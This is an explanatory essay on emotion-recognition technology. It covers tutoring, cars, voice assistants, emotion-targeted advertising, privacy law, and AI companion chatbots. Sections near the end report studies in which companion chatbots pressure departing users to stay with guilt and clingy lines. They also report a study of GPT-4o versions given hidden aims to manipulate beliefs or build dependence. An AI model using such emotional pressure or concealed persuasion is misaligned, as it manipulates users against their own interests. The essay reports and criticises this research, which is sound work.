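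In January 2024, Embodied (2024) announced software that let its children's robot, Moxie, interpret a child's emotional state from facial expressions. The software also gave Moxie a long-term memory, so that children would feel they were "building a lasting relationship". Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company ran out of money that December after an investor withdrew. The $799 robots needed a constant connection to the company's servers, and Embodied offered no refunds. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* described videos of children crying as their parents explained that Moxie would stop talking.

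Distress at an involuntary separation is one sign of a close bond, and some of these children clearly showed it. By Khan and Blagrove's standard, that alone doesn't make it an attachment, since the videos don't show whether the children had turned to Moxie for comfort when they were frightened. The videos also can't show how common the distress was among the tens of thousands of families who had used the robot, because parents are more likely to post a video of a sobbing child than of an indifferent one. Nobody knows how much the emotion recognition contributed, since Moxie also told jokes, played games and remembered things about the child, and any of these could create a bond.

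A broken robot may be harder to grieve for than a deleted app. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) applies the idea of ambiguous loss, in which a lost companion is neither fully present nor fully gone. A Moxie robot that no longer speaks but still stands on the bedroom shelf closely fits this description.

Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners that they could keep their robots running by installing an update and hosting the software at home before the servers closed on January 30. Yang and colleagues criticised the short notice, the lack of support and the technical skill this required. They also showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible. Participants named the company most often, but also parents, developers and the government. They were almost evenly divided on whether companies should have to keep such a service running.

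Their most common technical suggestion was that the robot should keep some basic functions without the internet. A company could ensure this even if it later failed, as long as it planned for that possibility before selling the first robot. Before buying, parents could also ask how long the servers will run and what the robot can do without them.

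## Interfaces that respond to frustration, fatigue and tone of voice

A car can prompt a yawning driver to take a break without simulating concern. Tutoring programs and cars use emotion labels to help with a task, so researchers can check whether students learn more or drivers crash less. Voice assistants are harder to judge because people use them for many purposes, from setting a timer to talking about a bad day.

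### A computer that apologised

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested whether a computer could relieve frustration that it had caused. They told 70 people that the study was a test of a web game and that they might win $100. For half of the players, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on, as if the connection were slow. These players reported more frustration than the others.

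After five minutes the game stopped and the computer presented one of three questionnaires. The first ignored people's feelings, and the second let them report problems and vent. The third asked mostly the same questions as the second but also responded to the answers. If someone reported a lot of frustration, it might write, "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." It then asked whether that was right, sympathised, and apologised for the computer's part in the bad experience.

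Everyone then played the game, which was deliberately boring, without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to 20. People who had received the sympathetic replies played significantly longer than the other two groups. Judging from the reported t-values, they played about 0.8 standard deviations longer than the group whose feelings the computer ignored and 1.2 longer than the group that only vented.

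Klein and colleagues concluded that the replies had relieved frustration. However, the replies also lengthened play among people who had no delays, and the effect was not significantly larger among those who had delays, so the replies may simply have made the computer more pleasant to use. Playing a boring game for longer is also only an indirect sign of relief.

The program asked users about their frustration, so it did not need to recognise it. Klein and colleagues named automatic recognition as a next step. Klein, Moon and Picard's longer paper of the same title also discusses possible misuse. One obvious possibility is that a company could apologise for a fault instead of fixing it because apologising is cheaper.

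### A tutor that noticed boredom

AutoTutor is a program that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. It asks a hard question, for example how a computer loads its operating system, and compares the student's replies with the answers it expects. It then gives hints, corrects mistakes or asks the student to say more.

Sidney D'Mello and colleagues built a version of AutoTutor that also detects boredom, confusion and frustration from the conversation and the student's posture and face. They chose these states because students often experience them, whereas most of Ekman's six emotions are rare in lessons. Across five earlier AutoTutor studies, boredom made up 18% of observations, confusion 17% and frustration 13%. The detector chose among these three states and a neutral one, and was right about half the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

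Hand-written rules chose the on-screen tutor's remarks, expression and voice based on the current emotion label, the confidence in that label, the previous label, the student's general ability and the quality of the latest answer. If the student seemed bored, the tutor might say "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and offer to help them get through it. Its remarks always attributed the problem to the material or the tutor, never to the student. The label did not affect the hints and questions, which depended on what the student knew.

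In 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 84 students to the new tutor or the ordinary one for two half-hour sessions. They measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.3/0.6, or one half.

Among students who knew little beforehand, those with the emotion-aware tutor learned about 0.7 standard deviations more in the second session than those with the ordinary tutor. They also did better on related topics that the tutor had not covered. There was no such benefit in the first session. Students who knew more never benefited from the emotion-aware tutor, and they learned less with it in the first session. The researchers concluded that a tutor should not offer support until a student needs it.

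The result is plausible but weakly supported, because splitting 84 students by tutor and prior knowledge leaves about 21 in each group. *Tough Love*, a study of an on-screen character that responded positively or negatively to students, also found that the character's emotions influenced only students with little prior knowledge. Neither study shows that detecting emotions mattered, since a tutor that encouraged beginners at random might have worked as well.

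### One label, several remedies

AutoTutor could identify a student's emotion correctly and still respond unhelpfully. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of emotion-aware teaching programs, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues use boredom as an example. According to the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun, students get bored when they see little value in a task, when it is too easy, or when it is too hard. These students need, respectively, a reason to care, a harder problem and an easier one.

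The wrong remedy can make things worse. In one study that the review describes, researchers told students who were weak at maths that it was relevant to their lives, and the students then valued maths less, apparently because they found the message threatening. A program that detects boredom therefore also needs to find out the cause, and the student's recent answers may be a better guide to that than their facial expression.

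Confusion can help people learn. In two experiments with 63 and 76 learners, two on-screen characters contradicted each other about flawed scientific studies. The contradictions improved test scores substantially, but only when they confused the learner. D'Mello and colleagues think the benefit comes from the effort of resolving the confusion. Aura's learning procedure penalised confusion, so it may step in just as a reader is about to work something out.

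The students who benefit most also differ from program to program, and they aren't always the weaker ones. GazeTutor used an eye tracker to detect when students looked away, told them to pay attention, and repeated what they had missed. Among its 48 learners, those with high scholastic aptitude gained much more than average, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse with it.

The most informative test in the review used a spoken physics tutor called UNC-ITSPOKE, which added an explanation when students in one group answered correctly but sounded unsure. A second group received extra explanations at random moments, and a third received none. Among the 72 students, the adaptive version had only a slight advantage, which was not statistically significant. Errors in detecting uncertainty had reduced the number of times the program could help. A study of 61 children also found no significant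 difference overall between an on-screen companion that mirrored their expressions and posture and one that made prerecorded movements.

These studies were small and used old detectors. But when researchers separated the effect of sensing from the effect of giving more help or moving more, they found no clear benefit from sensing.

### Matching the car's voice to the driver

In *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion*, Nass, Jonsson and colleagues (2005) asked 40 people to drive in a simulator. *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005) gives more detail about the same experiment. The simulator was a PlayStation 2 racing game with pedals and a steering wheel.

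Participants first watched about five minutes of happy or upsetting film clips. While they drove, a recorded woman's voice made 36 remarks, including a question about how they thought the car was performing. Every driver heard the same words, but half heard them in an energetic voice and half in a subdued one.

Drivers who heard a car voice that matched their mood had, on average, less than half as many accidents as those who heard a mismatched one. They also talked to the car more. In Boing Boing's *A Morose and Downbeat Woman is My Co-Pilot* (2010), the social scientist Clifford Nass wrote that upset drivers had about twice as many accidents with a happy voice as with a subdued one. He attributed this to the mental effort of processing an emotion that differs from your own, which distracts you from the road.

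The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Each combination of mood and voice had only ten drivers. The paper reports p < 0.05 for the difference in accidents, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. A second measure, how quickly drivers responded to the sound of a horn, did not differ significantly. No one drove in silence, so the experiment can't show that a matching voice is safer than no voice.

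The car also didn't have to detect drivers' moods, because film clips had induced them. Detection errors could easily cancel the benefit of matching the voice to the driver's mood. Suppose a mismatched voice doubles the accident rate, and 10% of drivers are upset while the rest are happy. An always energetic voice would be wrong for 10% of drivers. An adaptive voice whose detector is right 85% of the time would be wrong for 15%, so it would cause more accidents.

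Jonsson and colleagues also warn that a voice that follows every change in the driver's emotions would be exhausting and disturbing. They recommend considering both fleeting emotions and longer moods. Because a mood lasts longer than a flash of irritation, the software has more time to collect evidence of it.

### What to do about an angry driver

*Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (Braun, Weber and Alt, 2020) reviews research on cars that respond to drivers' emotions. Two of the three researchers worked for the carmaker BMW. Anger is by far the most studied emotion in driving, and most simulator studies found that it makes people drive worse. However, an analysis of everyday driving found that angry drivers controlled the car about as well as calm ones but chose to drive aggressively. If so, the car has to influence the driver's decisions rather than make up for lapses of attention.

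Trying to make the driver happier can also be unsafe. The usual model in this research associates the best driving with medium arousal and fairly pleasant valence, so an elated driver may be too excited to drive well. The table shows the results of various responses researchers have tried.

| Response | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic voice | 60 angry or sad drivers in Germany | drivers liked it most, and it eased anger and sadness |
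| Emoji showing the driver's emotion | the same 60 | could strengthen the bad mood |
| Coloured light in the car | the same 60 | drivers kept to their lane less well |
| Voice offering entertainment | the same 60 | measured valence rose, but drivers were more distracted and drove worse |
| Warning of traffic ahead | 55 drivers in the US | less aggression from people prone to anger, more from others |
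| Cool air for tired drivers | 67 drivers in Germany | less fatigue and better driving |

The offer of entertainment shows why valence is a poor measure of success in a car. Software that learned from its emotion labels would have kept making the offer while the driving got worse. The traffic warning, like AutoTutor's encouragement, helped some people and provoked others. The voice and the emoji both reflected the driver's emotion, but only the voice helped, possibly because sympathy gives an angry person a response, while an emoji only reminds them of their anger.

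In one set of simulator studies, angry drivers who chose their own music drove more aggressively than those without music, but they also reacted faster. A calmer playlist might reduce the aggression, though Braun and colleagues note that drivers may resent an obvious attempt to change their mood.

### Drowsiness and distraction

Carmakers have made much more progress with fatigue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) says that fatigue contributes to 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU. It requires cars to warn a driver who reaches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, at which the driver is sleepy and making some effort to stay awake.

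A car can detect drowsiness from the driving. A drowsy driver makes fewer of the tiny steering corrections that an alert driver constantly makes, and more large, sudden ones. The car's position in the lane also varies more. The system must be able to work without biometric information, such as facial recognition. Drivers can switch off the warnings, but these normally come back on the next time the car starts. Manufacturers must test the system on at least ten people.

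According to *Driver-Net* (2025), a paper on judging whether drivers are ready to take over from an automated car, these warnings became compulsory in every new vehicle in the EU in July 2024. Distraction warnings, which depend on where the driver is looking, were due to become compulsory in July 2026. Seeing Machines' *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* explains that the alert must start after the driver has looked at certain areas away from the road for at most six seconds at 20 km/h or more, and 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. In March 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a similar regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

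The *StreamingClaw Technical Report* (2026) describes AI software that analyses live video of a driver. Closed eyes trigger the highest of three alert levels, yawning the middle one, and looking down or using a phone the lowest.

Good results on recorded video don't guarantee a good product. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) lists the difficulties: the light in a car changes quickly, the camera often has no clear view of the driver's hands or face, and harmless actions can look like dangerous ones. A warning system also has to turn labels that flicker from frame to frame into one steady alert.

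Fatigue is an easier case than anger, mainly because its signs are often dangerous in themselves. A driver whose eyes are closed can't see the road, so the software doesn't need to infer an emotion. EU law also treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

Sleepy drivers generally need to stop and rest, whether they are tired from a night shift or a party. An angry driver may need sympathy, a different route or silence, depending on the person and the cause. A car that is driving itself can stop in a safe place if the driver isn't ready to take over. A needless drowsiness warning does little harm unless the alarms are so frequent that drivers switch them off.

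The Commission described fatigue detection technology as relatively immature and set requirements that manufacturers could realistically meet. It exempted vehicles that can't go faster than 70 km/h, partly because steering in towns varies too much to reveal drowsiness.

### Voice assistants that hear tone

Voice assistants can respond to tone in two ways. In the older design, one program transcribes the words and a separate classifier gives the voice an emotion label. The language model then writes a reply based on the transcript and a note such as "sad, confidence 0.6". In the newer design, the model processes the recording directly. Wu and colleagues describe how an encoder converts the sound into numbers that the model handles together with text.

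A classifier limited to six emotions may label a weary "Great, another meeting" as sad or neutral, and the model that receives the label gets no information about the sarcasm. A model that processes the sound directly could pick it up. But a separate label is easier to supervise, because developers can record it, measure how often it is wrong, ignore it when confidence is low, or show it to the user. A model that processes sound directly may react to a tone of voice even if nobody asked it to recognise emotions, and its developers can't easily tell whether the tone or the words prompted the reply.

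Such models may also make little use of the sound of speech. Jing and Laban cite research in which audio language models relied mainly on the words and tended to answer "neutral" when the words gave no clue to the emotion. In another study they cite, models followed the words far more often than a conflicting tone of voice, even when the researchers told them to trust the voice.

Researchers often give the transcript to one model and the recording to another, then treat the difference in results as the effect of the sound, even though the models also differ. Jing and Laban used the same model, GPT-audio, for both. Conflict between words and voice raised its error rate when it had the recording, but had no consistent effect when it had only the transcript. When a different model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts, the apparent effect of conflict reversed in one collection. Simple classifiers did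 better than audio models on conflicting speech, but this comparison is also imperfect because the classifiers had trained on labelled examples and the audio models had only instructions.

Developers can test whether a voice assistant responds to tone by recording the same sentence in a calm voice and a trembling one, then comparing the replies. If the replies differ, the developers still need to ask speakers which one suited them.

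Amazon tried a different use of tone with Halo, a wristband launched in 2020. Its optional Tone feature analysed the wearer's voice for energy and positivity, and Amazon presented it as a way to learn how you might sound to others. This was a sensible goal, since El-Tawil and colleagues' speech model predicted listeners' ratings far better than the speakers' own. But a friend or colleague knows things that the annotators didn't, such as that you always sound flat on the phone. Amazon closed the whole Halo line in 2023, so Tone's disappearance isn't good evidence of how well it worked.

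### Is there an emotion to detect?

In *How emotion is made and measured* (2007), Kirsten Boehner, Phoebe Sengers and colleagues criticise the assumption behind most of these systems that an emotion is a piece of information inside a person, which a machine can detect and transmit. In their view, people make emotions partly by expressing them, responding to one another and interpreting what happened. Someone who hears "you seem angry" may think about it and reply, "No, I'm worried." The conversation has helped to settle what the feeling is, so a sensor could not have detected it beforehand.

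Boehner and colleagues' objection goes further than Barrett's. Barrett and colleagues think information about the situation could make facial movements more useful as evidence of emotion. If Boehner and colleagues are right, some feelings are still unsettled when the machine measures them, so more data wouldn't make them identifiable. Systems would do better to help people understand and express their emotions.

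Some designers have built systems on this principle. Affector, by Sengers, Boehner and others, linked two colleagues' offices by video and distorted the picture according to a set of rules. The colleagues could change the rules and decided between them what the distortions meant. Affective Diary, by a Swedish group that included Anna Ståhl and Kristina Höök, recorded movement and arousal with an armband and displayed them as abstract coloured figures beside the day's text messages and photographs. Users could alter the figures and work out for themselves why one was red at four o'clock. MindMirror is a more conventional compromise, since it still starts by labelling an office worker's state but lets the worker replace that label with their own report.

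Letting people interpret their own signals has risks too. In an experiment that D'Mello and colleagues describe, learners studying difficult material heard heartbeats that were supposedly their own. They reported more positive, energetic feelings than people who heard none, and they scored better, but only on questions that required inference. Whether the heartbeats were fast or normal made no difference. So people can find meaning in a signal that doesn't come from their bodies, and an inaccurate display might change how they feel without their noticing.

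The objection matters most when a feeling is open to interpretation, as when a student is bored or a speaker sounds flat. It matters much less when a driver is falling asleep, since the car should sound an alarm even if the driver denies being tired.

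## Manipulation through inferred emotional states

A car can detect that a driver is sleepy and sound an alarm to protect the driver. A hotel chain that bought the same signal could offer that driver a room at double the usual price. The signal would be equally accurate in both cases, but the hotel would be using it for its own benefit, and the driver wouldn't know why the offer had appeared.

### Service, persuasion and manipulation

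*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. Persuasion, by contrast, openly gives people reasons they can weigh, and a service helps them towards a goal they have chosen.

Suppose a music service estimates that a listener is lonely at midnight. Playing the quiet songs they asked for serves the listener. Showing a banner that says the annual plan costs 20% less is persuasion, because the listener can check the price and decline. It becomes manipulation if the service holds the banner back until the loneliness score is high and then writes "You don't have to be alone tonight".

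Shen and colleagues separate whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. Hidden influence can serve the interests of the person being influenced, as when a playlist is secretly chosen to cheer someone up. How wrong the influence is depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is, how much power the influencer has, and whether the person can undo the result.

The worry about emotion recognition combines five claims:

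1. Some emotional states make people easier to influence.
2. A label can reveal when someone is in such a state.
3. The system can time or word its action to suit that state.
4. The operator's aim differs from the person's.
5. The person can't see this happening.

If all five conditions hold, an operator can use emotion labels to get people to act against their own interests. The first, second, third and fifth need evidence, but the fourth is easier to accept because a platform funded by advertising or subscriptions earns more when people buy more or stay longer, whether or not that is good for them.

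### Which states make people vulnerable?

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that people who don't feel good about themselves are more likely to buy something, and that advertisers know it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Her remark is evidence of what advertisers believe, but it doesn't measure how people behave.

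Low mood is unlikely to make people easier to influence in every way. A lonely person may welcome an offer of company but ignore an offer of car insurance, and an angry person may refuse anything a company suggests. An operator would have to find out which emotional states help sell which products. A large platform can do this by showing the same advertisement to people in different moods and comparing the sales.

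### A weak label can still pay

Emotion labels can be useful for manipulation even though they are often wrong, because a seller that misreads a customer wastes only one advertisement. Errors are more serious in tutoring, where misreading a student harms the person the system is meant to help.

Suppose that 20% of a platform's users feel low at any moment. They buy a face cream after 2% of the advertisements they see for it, and other users buy it after 1%. The platform's detector flags 60% of the users who feel low and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Out of every 100 users, it flags 12 who feel low and 24 who don't, so two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

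| Ten million advertisements | Shown at random | Shown to flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Reach people who feel low | 2 million | 3.3 million |
| Jars sold | 120,000 | about 133,000 |

Although the detector performs poorly, using it lets the seller sell 13,000 more jars and exposes 1.3 million more people who are feeling low to the pitch. The seller has a reason to use the detector if the profit on those extra jars exceeds the cost of running it.

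The result depends on the invented buying rates. If people in a low mood buy no more than others, even a perfect detector earns the seller nothing. A seller would also have to check whether the detector predicts purchases better than the data it already has, such as people's past purchases.

A system can also exploit emotional states without labelling them. Software that learns from sales might detect that people buy more after scrolling late at night or deleting a photograph. It would then show them more advertisements at those moments, even if nobody at the company had thought about loneliness or shame.

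### Don't salespeople do the same?

Good salespeople notice when a customer is tired or flattered, and probably judge it better than most software does. People used such judgments to manipulate others long before computers, but that doesn't excuse the practice. For example, a salesman manipulates a widow if he waits until she is crying to show her the expensive coffin.

The comparison with a salesman also leaves out some differences. The customer can see him, knows what he wants and can leave the shop. He serves one customer at a time, and he can't read her private messages or remember what she bought on bad days over the past five years. A platform may be able to do both for millions of people, none of whom can see how it treats the others. The strongest reason to worry more about software is that it can observe so many people without their noticing, even if each of its judgements is worse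 than a person's.

### Facebook and teenagers' feelings

In May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how algorithms could use the posts and contacts of young people, some as young as 14, to work out when they felt "worthless", "insecure", "stressed" or a "failure". It also explained how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". Business Insider reported that Facebook had shared the document with one of Australia's four largest banks. *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017) put the number of young people in the data at more than six million.

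In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook replied that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". The company wrote that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated and nobody had used them to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review. In The Guardian's *I'm an ex-Facebook exec* (2017), a former executive said that such targeting was possible on the platform.

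The leaked presentation and the denial could both be accurate. The presentation also described how young people's moods changed over the week, with Monday to Thursday for "building confidence" and the weekend for "broadcasting achievements". An advertiser with no tool for finding sad individuals could still reach more insecure teenagers by running a campaign on Tuesdays, relying on how common the feeling is that day.

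Wynn-Williams made a stronger accusation in 2025, testifying that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she said, the company treated it as a good time to sell her a beauty product. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, her written answers to the subcommittee, Wynn-Williams (2025) listed the data used for these inferences: posts people had written or deleted, photographs, comments, private conversations, and information from data brokers about their health and finances. She wrote that the practice was widespread throughout her years at the company, from 2011 to 2017.

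Meta, Facebook's parent company, described her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*.

Some internal messages, which Senator Chuck Grassley quoted in a letter to Meta (Grassley, 2025), support part of her account. An employee confirmed seeing a research topic about "young mothers and their emotional state", and later called the matter a "slippery slope" because it involved some behavioural targeting, which means choosing advertisements according to what people do online. This practice is common in the industry and need not involve emotions, so the messages show that the research existed but not that anyone sold advertisements based on it.

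In September 2025, Grassley and two other senators noted that Meta had not disputed the accuracy of the published records, according to Capitol Releases' *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children*. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March that Meta had still not fully answered their questions about advertising to teenagers, and Grassley (2026) repeated the complaint in July.

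Both sides agree that someone at Facebook analysed the feelings young people expressed and that an advertiser received the results. The claim that Facebook sold access to individual teenagers at their low points rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's account. She testified under oath and had worked closely with senior executives, but her job was in policy, not advertising, and the company had fired her. When a senator asked whether the practice had stopped, she answered "Not to my knowledge", but she had left in 2017. None of these records reports how accurate the inferences were or compares sales with and without them, so they can't show how much influence the method gave advertisers.

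### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The best experimental evidence on emotional pressure comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest conversations.

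The researchers tested six apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified each reply to the goodbye. The share of replies that put emotional pressure on the user to stay was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation. None of its replies pressured the user to stay.

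The audit can't show that the companies intended the pressure. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on such services, so a character may be possessive because its creator wanted it to be. A polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" Still, Flourish's result shows that a chatbot can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

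In the next experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five kinds of pressure taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

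| Reply to the goodbye | Share of pressure replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
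| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The remaining 3% of pressure replies in the audit ignored the goodbye.)

Every kind of pressure kept people longer than the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which is consistent with the number of messages. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds. Much of what people wrote was an attempt to leave politely. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of participants repeated that they were going.

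The chatbot's promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, while other kinds of pressure worked partly by making them angry enough to reply. Enjoyment explained none of the effect, so a company could not fairly say that people stayed because they were having a good time. In a further experiment, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the chatbot doesn't need a close relationship with someone to delay them.

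People often recognized the pressure, rating all five kinds as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The promise of one more thing kept them longest, but it did not make them more likely to abandon the app or complain about it. An operator that tracked both usage and complaints would therefore learn to prefer it.

The chatbots that De Freitas and colleagues studied did not need emotion recognition. The apps responded to the words of a goodbye, and in the experiments the researchers had chosen the reply in advance. The results show that well-timed emotional language can change what people do in the next minute or two. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot that detected that a user was lonely could keep that user talking longer.

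### Advice with a hidden aim

Shen and colleagues measured changes in belief instead of time. They asked 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. With someone who felt they had no one to talk to, the harmful aim might be to make them depend on the chatbot, and the benign one to support them without making them dependent. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", from 0 to 100.

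The researchers first tried four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion in text. Of the scores these produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.14). A mild suggestion can change someone's mind more than a conversation full of flattery.

They then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the best predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The best model had a typical error of 20 points, while assuming the average change for everyone would give an error of about 22, the standard deviation of the changes. The predictions are too imprecise for judging what a conversation did to one person, but they might help an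 operator choose between two scripts for thousands of people.

Adding details such as each participant's age and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four models. The chatbots that personalised their advice also relied on a questionnaire about topics such as values and personality, and had no estimate of how the person felt during the conversation. Shen and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether tailored political messages persuade people more than good generic ones, so knowing more about someone doesn't guarantee more influence over them.

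The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so a 15-point shift may have reversed within hours. Some of the change may also come from people placing the slider slightly differently the second time.

### What happens when people can see it

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether exposing manipulation weakens it. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some also saw on screen which tactics the chatbot's messages used, how those tactics might work and what the hidden aim was. This group's beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than other participants' beliefs did.

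This supports the claim that manipulation works largely because it is concealed. One person who tried an early version said they felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The effect might be smaller in real use, where nobody tells the warning software what the hidden aim is. The experiment's chatbot was always manipulative, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how often such warnings would turn people against honest advice.

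Emotion recognition could make influence harder to notice, because the manipulation may lie in the timing. For example, an ordinary advertisement for face cream contains no manipulative tactic, so to recognize the manipulation, a teenager would need to know that it appeared because she had just deleted a photograph.

### Does knowing the emotion add influence?

| | What the system responded to | Did it infer emotions? | What the evidence shows |
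|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, as described in the leak | posts and contacts | yes, without a camera or microphone | an analysis shared with an advertiser |
| Facebook, as Wynn-Williams described it | posts, deletions, messages and bought data | yes | sworn testimony, which the company denies |
| Companion apps | a written goodbye | not needed | longer conversations |
| Chatbots with a hidden aim | the conversation and, for some, a questionnaire | no separate estimate | a change in stated beliefs |

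None of the experiments in the table isolated the effect of an emotion label. The Turin experiment came closer. Its robot matched its lines to students' emotions and was no more persuasive overall than a neutral robot. But with 19 and 15 students in the two groups, the researchers would probably have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

A proper test would give three groups the same persuasive chatbot. For the first group, the chatbot would receive an estimate of each user's emotional state. For the second, it would receive an estimate taken from a different user, so its replies would be just as emotional but would match the user's state only by chance. For the third, it would receive no estimate. Researchers would then compare what people bought or believed a week later. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much knowing the user's emotion adds to the chatbot's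 influence.

Such a test would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, or about two points on Shen and colleagues' scale. An effect of that size, though small for any one user, would matter a lot to a company with a billion users. A platform could easily run the experiment, but it would have to obtain informed consent and protect participants from harmful aims.

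### Affective harm and estrangement from one's own feelings

The harm may also go beyond a bad purchase or a late night. Ifländer and colleagues define an *affective harm* as any effect of an AI system on someone's emotional states or functioning that does at least one of four things:

- sets back their psychological wellbeing
- undermines their emotional autonomy
- impairs their ability to regulate their own emotions
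- affects their ability to act in the world as themselves

Manipulation counts as a harm whether or not the person recognises it as one. A system is affectively unsafe if it infers or influences emotions and causes such harm in normal use. This definition includes companion apps that pressure people without needing to label their feelings.

Ifländer and colleagues sort these harms by what the system does (detecting emotions, provoking them or conversing with the person), how long the harm takes, and whom it affects. A face cream advertisement aimed at an insecure girl might upset her once, but if it is repeated for a year, she might come to see every photograph of herself as a problem. If the system wrongly treats girls in general as insecure, it also harms them as a group. People who expect a system to misread them may start to hide or limit what they feel.

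The theory's most ambitious part is affective self-alienation, the slow reshaping of a person's feelings, which a recommender's feed could also cause. Ifländer and colleagues compare it to *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they come to want only what their circumstances allow. They think emotions make the problem worse because emotions also direct attention. Someone who gradually stops caring about a friend also stops noticing the friend's absence, and so loses the feeling that would have led them to realize something was wrong.

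One difficulty for this theory is that friends, novels and falling in love also reshape people's feelings, often without their consent, and condemning all such influences would mean condemning growing up. Asking people whether they approve of the change doesn't settle the matter, because on this theory the same influence may have produced their approval. Ifländer and colleagues conclude that people's own reports at the time can't be the only evidence.

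Better evidence could come from a year-long experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to a companion app designed to maximise use, a similar app without that aim, or no app. Beforehand, all the volunteers would describe how they feel about the same set of situations, such as a friend cancelling dinner or an evening alone, and say which of these reactions they would want to keep. Friends who didn't know a volunteer's group would also describe that volunteer.

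The theory predicts that people in the first group would change more than the others, in ways they had said they didn't want, and that some of the change would remain after they stopped using the app. The direction of change would matter most. If they became less patient with friends and more uneasy when alone, their feelings would have shifted in ways that kept them on the app and made the company money, which we wouldn't expect from ordinary growing up. If the three groups changed in much the same way, that would count against the theory. Its defenders couldn't then cite the users' contentment as evidence of deep estrangement, because we would also expect users to be contented if the app had done them no harm.

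## Consent, privacy and the legal limits on emotion recognition

A person can have good reason to object to an emotion label even if nobody uses it to sell them anything. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, more than €600,000, over how it handled customers' phone calls. Callers knew that the bank recorded them, but not that software then searched the recordings for keywords and signs of emotion, or that staff used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back.

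The authority found that the bank had not told callers enough and had given them no effective way to object. In its view, only freely given, informed consent could justify analysing emotion in people's voices. It applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, because the EU did not yet have specific rules on emotion recognition.

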